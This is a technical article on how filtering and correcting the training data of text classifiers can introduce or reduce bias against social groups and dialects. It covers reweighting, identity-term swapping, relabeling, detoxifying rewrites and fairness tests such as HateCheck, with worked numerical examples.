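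For dialects, the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. Using a dialect model, Deas and colleagues estimated that about 0.11 percent of C4 documents were in African American English before the word list was applied and 0.08 percent after. At those rates, a training set of 6,000 passages would contain about seven examples before filtering and five afterward, too few in either case for a classifier to learn much about the dialect. RoBERTa would not make up for much of this, since the same dialect model classified only 0.03 percent of OpenWebText, part of RoBERTa's pretraining data, as African American English.

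Experiments on text generation show that removing toxicity can harm a model's handling of minority language. Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets (higher is worse). One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

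Crowd workers also judged GPT-2's continuations of tweets. Detoxification reduced the quality of the continuations more when the tweet was in African American English, and the model often changed the subject. However, Xu and colleagues changed a finished model rather than filtering its pretraining data. Three of the methods used a toxicity model while GPT-2 was generating text, a step that a sentiment classifier doesn't have. The method closest to a corpus filter was further training on harmless comments, and it was the only one that the workers did not rate as less fluent than the original model. The results are therefore better evidence of bias in toxicity labels than of how much damage a corpus filter would do.

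### Reasons to filter anyway

Much of the text about minorities that filters remove is harmful or useless for training. Of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" that Dodge and colleagues read, 78 percent were offensive or sexual. A classifier trained on these documents could associate the word with pornography, and removing them would do little harm to a news or review classifier.

In a study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers of African American English judged that C4's word list had also removed many texts that reinforced stereotypes about Black people or were inappropriate for a language model to produce. Even after filtering, they considered 24.5 percent of the texts in African American English stereotyping and 28.9 percent inappropriate, though they seldom agreed on which texts these were, so the exact figures are unreliable. About half of the texts with features of the dialect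 did not seem to be by native speakers, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated it. Keeping everything that resembles African American English would therefore also keep many caricatures of it.

Avoiding false alarms can also leave more abuse in the data. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a detector less sensitive to a group's speech also reduces that group's protection, and that a detector can look fair just because it detects little. For example, the Hatebase list flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people, but Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues attribute this to the list's lack of relevant terms. The list would probably miss much of the abuse aimed at transgender people for the same reason.

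The case against the C4 word list is therefore stronger than the case against filtering in general, especially when the training set is small enough for people to check what was removed.

### Limiting the losses

The first safeguard is to calculate the removal rate for each group, using all the retrieved passages that mention it, not only the flagged ones. Suppose 150 passages mention a group and the filter deletes 20 of them, or 13 percent, compared with 2 percent of the whole set. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 10 passages mention the group, a single deletion gives a rate of 10 percent, but it is almost no evidence that the filter treats the group differently.

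A high removal rate can be justified if the group attracts a lot of abuse, so someone has to read the passages. For example, if 130 of the 150 are harmless and 20 are hostile, and the filter deleted 14 harmless and 6 hostile ones, it wrongly removed 11 percent of the harmless passages and missed 70 percent of the hostile ones. Changing the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other, so this developer needs a better detector or should decide by hand which passages to remove.

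The choice of readers also affects which passages are judged toxic. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The developer should include readers from the groups concerned and tell all readers a passage's likely dialect and source. Searching for identity terms will not find passages in a minority dialect. A dialect model can suggest candidates, but a speaker of the dialect should confirm them before anyone calculates a removal rate. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend that developers who publish a word list also report how often it flags text about different groups.

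Finally, the filter needs exceptions for quotation and self-description. A hostile writer can also use quotation marks or a phrase like "as a gay man", so it is safer to have a person or a language model check passages with these patterns than to keep them all automatically. The checker should be instructed to consider who uses the offensive word, whom it refers to, and whether the writer endorses it. A news report of a councilman apologizing for a slur would then stay in the training set, while an article that repeats the slur with approval would be removed. The developer can test the instructions on HateCheck's pairs before running them on the corpus. The exception is not working if the checker gives the same verdict on "We fought hard for queer rights" and on the insult containing the same word.

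## Correcting the training set instead of deleting text

Many of the passages that bias a classifier are useful. A fair complaint about a restaurant is a good example of a negative review, even if too many of the reviews that mention the owner's nationality are negative. In the earlier example, a sentiment training set had 120 "bad" passages and 30 "great" ones that mentioned a certain group. Deleting 90 of the "bad" passages would balance the two labels but discard 60 percent of the training text about the group.

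The right correction depends on the problem. If the labels are right but the counts are unbalanced, the developer can weight the passages differently or add altered copies. If the labels are wrong, they need to be changed. If a passage is informative but abusive, a language model can rewrite it. The count of 120 to 30 would be the same in each of these cases, so the developer has to read some of the passages before choosing a correction.

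### Reweighting

A classifier's training loss is a sum over all the passages, so giving a passage a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. Reweighting uses this to make group and label statistically independent. If $N$ is the size of the training set, $N_g$ the number of passages that mention group $g$, $N_y$ the number with label $y$, and $N_{gy}$ the number with both, each passage of that kind gets the weight

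$$w_{gy} = \frac{N_g\,N_y}{N\,N_{gy}}.$$

With 3,000 passages per class, the "bad" passages that mention the group get a weight of 150 × 3,000 / (6,000 × 120) = 0.625, and the "great" ones get 2.5.

| Passages that mention the group | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled "bad" (such as "The Turkish owner overcharged us") | 120 | 0.625 | 75 |
| Labeled "great" (such as "The Turkish owner brought us free tea") | 30 | 2.5 | 75 |

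The other passages get weights of about 1.02 and 0.98, which keeps the two classes equal in size. The developer should calculate the weights after the last filter, because filtering changes the counts. In the earlier example, a biased noise filter left 114 "bad" and 18 "great" passages, which would need weights of about 0.58 and 3.67.

Reweighting adds no new text. If there were only 3 "great" passages alongside the 120 "bad" ones, each would need a weight of 20.5, and the classifier could simply memorize them. Weighting also magnifies labeling errors: if 6 of the 30 "great" passages are really complaints, they count as 15. The weights lose much of their effect if the classifier fits almost every training passage, since 2.5 times an error close to zero is still close to zero. They also balance only the term the developer counted, so weights based on "Turkish" may leave "kebab" linked to bad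 reviews. Steed and colleagues found that rebalancing did little to reduce bias in a pretrained model.

There is little evidence on how well reweighting works for text. Zhou and colleagues did not test it themselves, but they mention a 2020 study by Mozafari and colleagues in which it had some effect on racial bias in hate-speech detection. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) compared several corrections on Jigsaw's comments and reports that a method abbreviated "RW", presumably reweighting, did not harm the classifier. The paper also reports that adding new examples that kept the mention of a group but had the opposite label improved fairness without reducing accuracy. This could help when a group has too few favorable passages to weight.

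### Swapping identity terms

Counterfactual augmentation creates a copy of a passage with a different identity term and gives the copy the same label:

- Original, labeled "negative": "The Turkish owner overcharged us."
- Copy, labeled "negative": "The Dutch owner overcharged us."

*FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for this kind of work, distinguishes a two-sided version that keeps both sentences from a one-sided version that keeps only the copy.

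Swapping makes groups equal to each other but can leave them all associated with one label. Suppose 120 "bad" and 30 "great" passages mention group A, while 60 "bad" and 90 "great" ones mention group B. After two-sided swapping, each group appears in 180 "bad" and 120 "great" passages. The classifier can no longer learn a difference between the groups, but a mention of either still favors the negative label by 3 to 2. Reweighting could remove this remaining association.

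Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started from a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. They compared augmentation with two alternatives. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. "Counterfactual logit pairing" adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a swap changes the classifier's score:

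$$\sum_{x} J(f(x),y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lvert g(x)-g(x')\rvert.$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, $g(x)$ is the score before the classifier converts it to a probability, $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's abstract lists blindness and the penalty, but not augmentation, as methods that reduced the differences in score between paired sentences. This is probably because augmentation only trains the classifier to label both sentences correctly, which it can do while giving them quite different scores.

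The main danger is that a swap can change the correct label. Garg and colleagues note that many people use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight", so they also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where a swap is less likely to change the label. Blindness treats the "gay" and "straight" sentences as identical, and it cannot produce pairs that differ in more than one word, such as "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Swaps can also produce implausible text, as when replacing "Chinese" with "Mexican" in restaurant reviews would produce praise for authentic Mexican dumplings.

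Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, found many such errors when they swapped terms for social groups in Dutch posts. They took 2,649 posts containing one of 85 such terms and used four methods to make between 15,000 and 49,000 altered posts. Two methods used a language model to make the swaps, another used a dictionary arranged by type of group, and the last kept any swap that GPT-2 rated at least as probable as the original. The results included people who "speak Latina" and someone "coming out as old". One method replaced "black" with "white" in a Dutch idiom that means to discredit someone.

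They fine-tuned a Dutch hate-speech classifier on each set of altered posts. They tested fairness on 2,890 short sentences made by inserting the identity terms into templates such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]".

| Measure | Before | After, across the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real posts | 0.75 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.38 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
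| Change in prediction after a swap, harmless sentences | 0.36 | 0.001 to 0.011 |
| Change in prediction after a swap, toxic sentences | 0.11 | 0.20 to 0.32 |

Swapping almost eliminated the differences on harmless sentences but made those on toxic sentences worse. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies added noise. It may also be that the original classifier flagged text so readily that it caught most toxic sentences regardless of which group they mentioned. It recognized 91 percent of offensive posts, compared with 80 or 81 percent after fine-tuning on the altered posts, and a classifier that misses more toxic sentences can miss them unevenly across groups. The small gain in accuracy may come partly from having much more training data. The GPT-2 method gave the smallest parity gap even though it often broke Dutch grammar, so natural-sounding copies may matter less than one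 would expect.

A trained model can avoid some of the errors of a word list. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected 98,583 examples of people changing the gender, race or age in a text, and trained a model to do the same. Given the text "women like shopping", the word to change ("women") and the target "man", the model writes "men like shopping". It also adjusts the words that depend on the change, so in one passage Queen Victoria becomes King Victor and the pronouns become "he" and "his". It leaves words like "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged, because the purpose is to break their association with a gender.

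According to Qian and colleagues, models fine-tuned on the altered data showed less demographic bias and performed as well as before. They acknowledge that the method does not preserve all facts. An altered review is still plausible, but a news story about King Victor is false. Such errors matter little when training a classifier that only has to recognize the topic, provided nobody reuses the text as a source of information.

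It is unclear whether using a language model is worth the extra effort. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that language-model paraphrases reduced the performance gap between genders from 7.2 to 1.9 percent. Plain gender swaps appear to have reduced it to 0.7 percent in the same test, though the paraphrases gave the best overall accuracy.

### Relabeling

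A search for negative reviews might retrieve "The Turkish owner never smiles, but I'd cross town for her lentil soup." This text is useful once its label is changed from "bad" to "great". If 30 of the 120 "bad" passages are like this, relabeling them changes the training set from 120 "bad" and 30 "great" passages to 90 and 60. The weights needed to balance the two classes then change from 0.625 and 2.5 to about 0.83 and 1.25, so it makes sense to relabel before reweighting.

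Zhou and colleagues found that relabeling worked better than automatic debiasing. With GPT-3's help, they relabeled 954 tweets, 12 percent of the tweets in African American English that annotators had called toxic. One automatic method, debiased training, pairs the classifier with a simple model that uses only the estimated dialect, to make the classifier less likely to learn from dialect itself. Another trains the classifier on only the third of the data for which an earlier classifier had the least confidence in the correct label.

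The table compares the three. The second column shows how strongly the training labels correlate with African American English. The last column shows how much more often the classifier flagged tweets by African American users than tweets by white users, in a separate set of tweets from users who had stated their race.

| Method | Correlation of dialect with toxic label | Harmless tweets in the dialect wrongly flagged | Gap between authors |
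|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.41 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Debiased training | 0.41 | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the data | 0.29 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabeling | 0.35 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Selecting the hardest examples weakened the correlation more than relabeling did, but the resulting classifier still wrongly flagged more tweets and treated the two groups of authors almost as unequally as before. A weaker correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier. Reweighting also works by weakening a correlation, which is another reason to check the labels first.

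Relabeling reduced the F1 score by 0.7 points, but the test labels probably have the same bias as the original training labels, so some of that loss may not be real. The new labels also had errors. Three of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84 percent on average, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong.

For a ReGen training set, a person can read all 150 passages that mention the group. The 30 "great" ones need to be included because correcting only the "bad" ones would bias the labels in the other direction. If a language model does the relabeling, it may repeat the bias that caused the problem. The developer can have it label each passage twice, once as written and once with a neutral word in place of the identity term, and read the passages where the two labels differ. Replacing one word would not work for dialect, which affects the whole text. Telling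 the labeler which dialect a passage is in may help, since annotators in the study by Sap and colleagues rated fewer tweets offensive when they knew the dialect.

### Labeling rules that work badly for one group

Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, developed an automatic correction for labels that come from rules. They describe their work as the first study of fairness in weak supervision. They start from the idea that every labeling rule has a "center", a kind of text on which it is most accurate, and that it becomes less accurate as texts become less like that center. In their model, the probability of a set of votes $\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^m$ and a true label $y$, each either +1 or −1, is

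$$P(\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^m,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\theta_y y + \sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\theta_j}{1+d_j}\,\lambda^j y\Big).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the strength of rule $j$, $d_j$ is the text's distance from that rule's center, $\theta_y$ reflects how common each class is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a single rule and equally common classes, the chance of a correct vote is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\theta/(1+d)}}.$$

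With $\theta = 1.5$, a rule is right 95 percent of the time at its center, 82 percent at a distance of 1 and 65 percent at a distance of 4. Shin and colleagues prove that a rule's accuracy on a group falls toward 50 percent, the same as guessing, as the group's texts get farther from the rule's center, even if the true labels are perfectly fair.

Their example is a bank that judges loan applications by credit score. The rule may work for people born in the country but fail for immigrants, who have had less time to build up credit. They found this pattern in an income dataset, where one rule was 90 to 100 percent accurate for one group and 60 to 70 percent for the other. In reviews, a rule that looks for "excellent" would miss praise such as "this spot slaps", so it would work less well for people who write that way.

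The repair, called source bias mitigation, first estimates how accurate each rule is for each group. It needs no true labels for this, only a comparison of how often the rules agree. If three rules make their mistakes independently, the accuracy score of rule 1 is

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^1\lambda^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda^1\lambda^3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\lambda^3]}},$$

where 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is the average product of two rules' votes, which is higher the more often they agree. If the averages are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then $a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.40 / 0.30} = 0.8$, which corresponds to 90 percent accuracy.

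When a rule is clearly less accurate for one group, the method replaces the rule's votes on that group's texts. It turns all the texts into vectors, finds the most similar text from the group with higher accuracy, and copies the rule's vote on that text. For example, if the closest match to "this spot slaps" is "this place is excellent", the first review receives the second one's positive vote. The simplest version compares the original vectors. Two other versions first shift the lower-accuracy group's vectors to overlap with the other group's, using optimal transport, a technique that maps one set of points onto another while moving them as little as possible overall. The corrected votes then go through the usual weak supervision steps.

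Shin and colleagues tested this on two collections of online comments, CivilComments and HateXplain. In CivilComments they compared comments that mentioned Black people with all others, and in HateXplain they compared comments that targeted a racial group with those that did not. The rows marked "repaired" use the version that had the smallest gaps.

| Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
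|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, true labels | 0.893 | 0.251 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| CivilComments, weak labels | 0.854 | 0.223 | 0.560 | 0.546 |
| CivilComments, repaired | 0.882 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| HateXplain, true labels | 0.698 | 0.755 | 0.238 | 0.121 |
| HateXplain, weak labels | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
| HateXplain, repaired | 0.612 | 0.687 | 0.072 | 0.037 |

On CivilComments, the parity gap was almost seven times as large with weak labels as with true labels. Much of this probably came from one badly designed rule. The researchers used seven rules, each of which marked a comment as toxic if it contained a word from that rule's list. The rule for race, whose list included "black", "american" and "canada", had a parity gap of 0.634 on its own. Taking "black" off the list would have been simpler than correcting the training set.

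The repair nearly eliminated the gap, but it also made the classifier almost useless for finding toxic comments. Given that about a tenth of the comments were toxic, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the classifier caught roughly 21 percent of them before the repair and 3 percent afterward. A classifier that flags almost nothing will have small gaps whatever it has learned. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments.

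The very small parity gap is also suspicious because annotators had marked as toxic 31.5 percent of the comments that mentioned Black people and 10.6 percent of the others. If those labels are right, a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 0.21. The ideal gap is smaller if the labels are biased, but nobody can tell from these figures how much smaller.

HateXplain gives better evidence for the method. The repair increased accuracy and F1 and reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.133 to 0.037. The word lists alone performed close to chance on this dataset, so the researchers had added five versions of Detoxify as labeling rules. Combining the repair with a standard technique that adjusts the decision threshold for each group reduced the parity gap to 0.002, with an F1 score of 0.694. The threshold technique alone achieved almost the same gap, but its F1 was only 0.515.

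On the income data, one version of the matching increased the parity gap from 0.475 to 0.893, possibly because the dataset's encoding of categories distorted the distances. With text, the nearest match might be about the same subject but express the opposite opinion.

These experiments used rules to label comments that other people had already collected for the task. ReGen has to find its passages in a general corpus, and the repair could not recover favorable reviews that the search missed. The repair also needs several sources of labels, and at least three to estimate their accuracy. A developer could use the query, the model that fills in a blank and a language model as the three sources, but their errors might not be independent, and nobody has tested this. The developer would also have to know which group each passage belongs to.

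### Rewriting harmful passages

If a passage contains useful information in abusive language, a language model can rewrite it:

- Original, labeled "negative": "Worst curry in town, and these filthy foreigners can't even count change."
- Rewritten, labeled "negative": "Worst curry in town, and they gave me the wrong change."

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, automated this with two models. One rewrites the passage, while a smaller one, trained on hate speech, helps to identify words to avoid. At each step, the method lowers the probability of the words that the hate-speech model favors much more than the rewriting model does. This resembles self-debiasing, but it changes the training data instead of a finished model's output. The method writes several versions of each passage and chooses the one with the highest value of

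$$\lambda\,(1-t) + (1-\lambda)\,s,$$

where $t$ is its Detoxify score, $s$ is its similarity to the original, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A version with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.825. One with a toxicity of 0.20 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.85, so the method would choose the more toxic version because it is more faithful.

Untreated GPT2-XL produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54 percent of prompts. After training on the rewritten text, this fell to 18 percent, compared with 42 percent for the best competing methods. The comparison did not include deleting the toxic passages. Detoxify both selected the rewritten passages and scored the results, which probably made the method look better than it is.

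Instructing a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite the text, without the hate-speech model, reduced the share only to 48 percent. With a larger rewriting model, adding the hate-speech model made little difference. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) also reports that a sufficiently trained language model can detoxify text without any specialized models. With current models, a carefully worded instruction may therefore be enough.

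For a sentiment classifier, a bigger problem is that rewriting can change how strongly a passage expresses an opinion. Shao and colleagues warn that their method can lose sarcasm and emotional intensity and make text sound like a template. A furious review might become a mild one that no longer fits its label. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that the rewritten examples in public datasets often depart from the original author's stance. It also notes that safety training makes language models very sensitive to toxic content, which could lead them to soften a passage too much. The developer should therefore label the rewritten passages again, without looking at the old labels, and read those whose label changes.

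Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied rewriting on a much larger scale. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 rewrite those that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. They then trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and fine-tuned them on harmless math problems. A model trained on the raw data complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. Training only on the safest pages raised this to 43.8 percent, while adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6 percent.

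Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten text entered training, along with examples of a model refusing harmful requests, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* With ordinary text generation, the safest models right after pretraining began with only safe text and received the other material 20 or 60 percent of the way through. The model that trained on only safe text throughout was the least safe. Both studies suggest that rewriting can be better than deletion for training a language model, but they measured responses to harmful requests, not whether a classifier treats social groups differently.

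One published example also shows why this kind of rewriting is unsuitable for many classification tasks. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and the opening mentions neither the place nor the year. The original was a factual caption with no hostility toward the victims, so it would be the better training example for a topic classifier.

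For classification, the instructions should tell the model to remove the abuse, keep the rest of the content, the tone and the type of text, and not restate a stereotype in politer words. A model that stays close to the original curry review might write "Worst curry in town, and as so often with immigrant owners, the change was wrong." A toxicity detector would probably accept this sentence, although it still blames the mistake on the owners' origin. Even a good rewrite of a complaint that mentions a group usually keeps both the mention and the negative label, so the ratio of 120 to 30 stays the same. The developer therefore has to count the identity terms again after rewriting and calculate any weights from the new counts.

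## Testing the finished classifier for inherited bias

A training set that looks balanced after filtering and correction can still produce a biased classifier, so the developer has to test the classifier itself.

### A controlled comparison

To find out whether a filter or correction worked, the developer trains the same classifier on four sets: the original passages, the filtered passages, the filtered and corrected passages, and a control made by randomly deleting as many original passages as the filter removed. The control is necessary because shrinking the training set can affect the results no matter which passages are removed. The encoder, training settings and test texts stay the same.

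The random deletions should match the filter's deletions class by class. If the filter removes 360 "bad" and 60 "great" passages, as in an earlier example, the control should lose the same numbers. Suppose the four classifiers then give these results, where "recognized" is the true positive rate for favorable reviews:

| Training set | Passages | Overall accuracy | Recognized, group mentioned | Recognized, other reviews | Gap |
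|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,000 | 89.3% | 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| Random control | 5,580 | 89.0% | 78% | 90% | 12 points |
| Filtered | 5,580 | 88.9% | 83% | 90% | 7 points |
| Filtered and corrected | 5,580 | 89.1% | 86% | 90% | 4 points |

The gap stays at 12 points in the control, so the smaller gap after filtering comes from which passages the filter removed. Most of the lost accuracy comes from having fewer passages to train on. The table shows both rates because a gap can also shrink when the classifier gets worse for everyone else.

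A filter that runs between retrieval rounds also changes the later searches, so its control has to delete random passages at the same point and rerun those searches. If a correction adds text, the control should add the same amount of random text.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, ran this last kind of comparison. Their toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments in its training data but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms and labeled them all harmless, assuming that published articles are not toxic. Of 1,000 passages checked, 99.5 percent were harmless. For the control, they added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead.

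Each version was trained ten times and tested on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all [identity]". Bias was measured as the sum of the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This total fell by 29 percent after the correction but rose by 5 percent in the control. Performance on real comments hardly changed.

This is encouraging for weak supervision, because the added passages came from a general corpus and had automatic labels. But the classifier was a convolutional network, an older design than RoBERTa. Steed and colleagues used the same Wikipedia comments and found that changing how often identity terms appeared had little effect on a pretrained model's bias.

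Repeated training matters because chance affects every run, for example through the order of the passages. ReGen's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points across five runs, depending on the task. Fairness gaps usually vary more because they depend on fewer texts. Suppose a gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and filtering lowers the average gap by 2 points. With ten runs per version, the margin of error for the improvement is about 1.4 points. With three runs it is about 3.4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

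### Changing only the identity term

The simplest test for bias compares a classifier's scores on sentences that differ only in the identity term. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the best-known set of such sentences for sentiment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and filled them with names and phrases like "my mom" and "my dad" to make 8,640 sentences. They collected scores from 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Some systems scored how positive a text was, and others scored the strength of one emotion, such as anger.

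Depending on the task, 75 to 86 percent of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender. Of the 36 systems that scored positivity, 29 gave lower scores to sentences with African American names than to those with European American names. Most differences were small, averaging no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the systems with a consistent gender bias. However, changing one word could shift a score by as much as 0.34.

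Systems without a consistent gender bias can still be sensitive to gender. On the emotion tasks, their scores for women and men differed by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 in each direction, more than in the systems with a consistent bias. They scored women higher in some sentences and men higher in others, so the differences canceled out in the overall average. A developer should therefore report the size of the individual differences as well as their average.

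Even a simple system trained only on the words in the competition's training tweets showed a small bias. The organizers had collected those tweets by searching for emotion words, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad concluded can be a source of bias. The regular-expression method also selects text by keyword, but people had labeled the competition's tweets.

If a classifier produces a score, the developer needs to check how well the scores separate toxic from harmless texts both within each group and across groups. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example with comments about "tall", "average" and "short" people. Within each group, a toxic comment has a 93 percent chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. When the groups are combined, the chance falls to 79 percent, because harmless comments about short people score higher than many toxic comments about the others.

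The problem Dixon and colleagues found persists in newer detectors. In the 2026 tests by Becker and colleagues, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. Several detectors made this kind of mistake, and one of the harmless texts they flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

### HateCheck and its successors

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases, divided into 29 functional tests that each check one ability. Eighteen tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organizations that work on online hate.

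Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two different collections of tweets. The first classifier was right on only 35 percent of the template sentences about women, compared with 69 to 74 percent for the other six groups. The second did better for women, at 52 percent, but was right on only 37 percent of the sentences about disabled people. The two classifiers had the same design, so Röttger and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data.

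Perspective correctly classified about 80 percent of sentences for every group, but only 4 percent of harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement. A classifier can therefore perform similarly across groups and still have a serious weakness. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

Researchers have since extended HateCheck to other languages and used it to test language models. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests for each of nine languages and 25 for Mandarin. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open language models misclassified 77 to 94 percent of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

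The most useful successor for measuring bias is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* by Wang and Song (2026). They tested four current language models on the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups. For each group $g$, they compared the errors with those on the same sentences about the other six groups:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\Big),$$

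where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ for group $g$ and 0 otherwise. They calculated this separately for hateful and harmless templates.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck. But Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. The models often described a missed sentence about women as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about another group as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not clearly reduce either gap. A developer who uses a language model to label or filter text should therefore test that model this way too.

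A developer can't use HateCheck directly on a sentiment or news classifier, because those classifiers have different classes, but can write similar tests for the task. For a review classifier, separate tests might contain favorable reviews that mention a group, unfavorable reviews that mention the same group, and favorable reviews that quote someone else's insult.

### Why template sentences can mislead

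The wording of a template can determine whether a test finds bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the encoder that ReGen uses, and tested it with seven of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates. They rewrote these in 40 ways without substantially changing their meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". The conclusion about gender bias changed in 13 of the 40 cases. A significant bias disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed direction in one.

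Rewording a later version of Dixon and colleagues' toxicity templates also changed the measured bias. Total differences in false negative rates rose from 1.22 to 2.77, while those in false positive rates fell from 7.69 to 5.78. One template supplied 72,000 of the roughly 76,000 sentences, so its wording largely determined the overall result.

Rewording the prompts is also a useful check on current models. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two models that appeared unbiased when rating places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents, and found that they still appeared unbiased when the prompts were reworded. But reversing the rating scale raised one model's refusal rate for the intelligence question from 10 to 61 percent when the prompt identified places by their coordinates. A low bias score can be misleading if the model declines to answer many of the questions.

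Comparisons between groups can also mislead if the test sentences differ from group to group. On HateCheck's harmless sentences, one of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of those about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On the templates shared by all groups, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Eight of the model's 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

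HateCheck's cases average nine words, while many reviews and news stories are much longer and mention a group only in passing. Template tests also can't show how a classifier treats people who write in a minority dialect. The developer therefore needs real text labeled by people. For toxicity, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large set of online comments in which crowd workers marked references to identity groups. For reviews, the developer can search for identity terms in the 38,000 examples of the Yelp test set that Yu and colleagues used.

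Text written by a language model is a poor substitute for human-written text when testing a classifier for bias. *HateBench* (2025) reports that a detector's performance on the same group can differ between the two.

Test sentences should also include terms that the correction did not target, because some corrections can move bias from one term to another. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) calls this side effect "bias shift". After a correction for "Turkish", for example, the developer should also test "immigrant" and "kebab".

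### How certain is a measured gap?

Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of 1,000 harmless sentences about group A and 9 percent of 1,000 other harmless sentences about group B. The gap is 4 points. If the two sets are independent, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points, so the true gap probably lies between 1.8 and 6.2 points. With only 200 sentences per group, the margin would be 5 points, and the result would be compatible with no gap at all.

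HateCheck is small by this standard, with between 106 and 178 harmless cases per group according to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). With 106 independent sentences per group, the same 4-point gap would have a margin of 6.8 points. Failing to find a significant gap with so few sentences is weak evidence that a classifier is fair.

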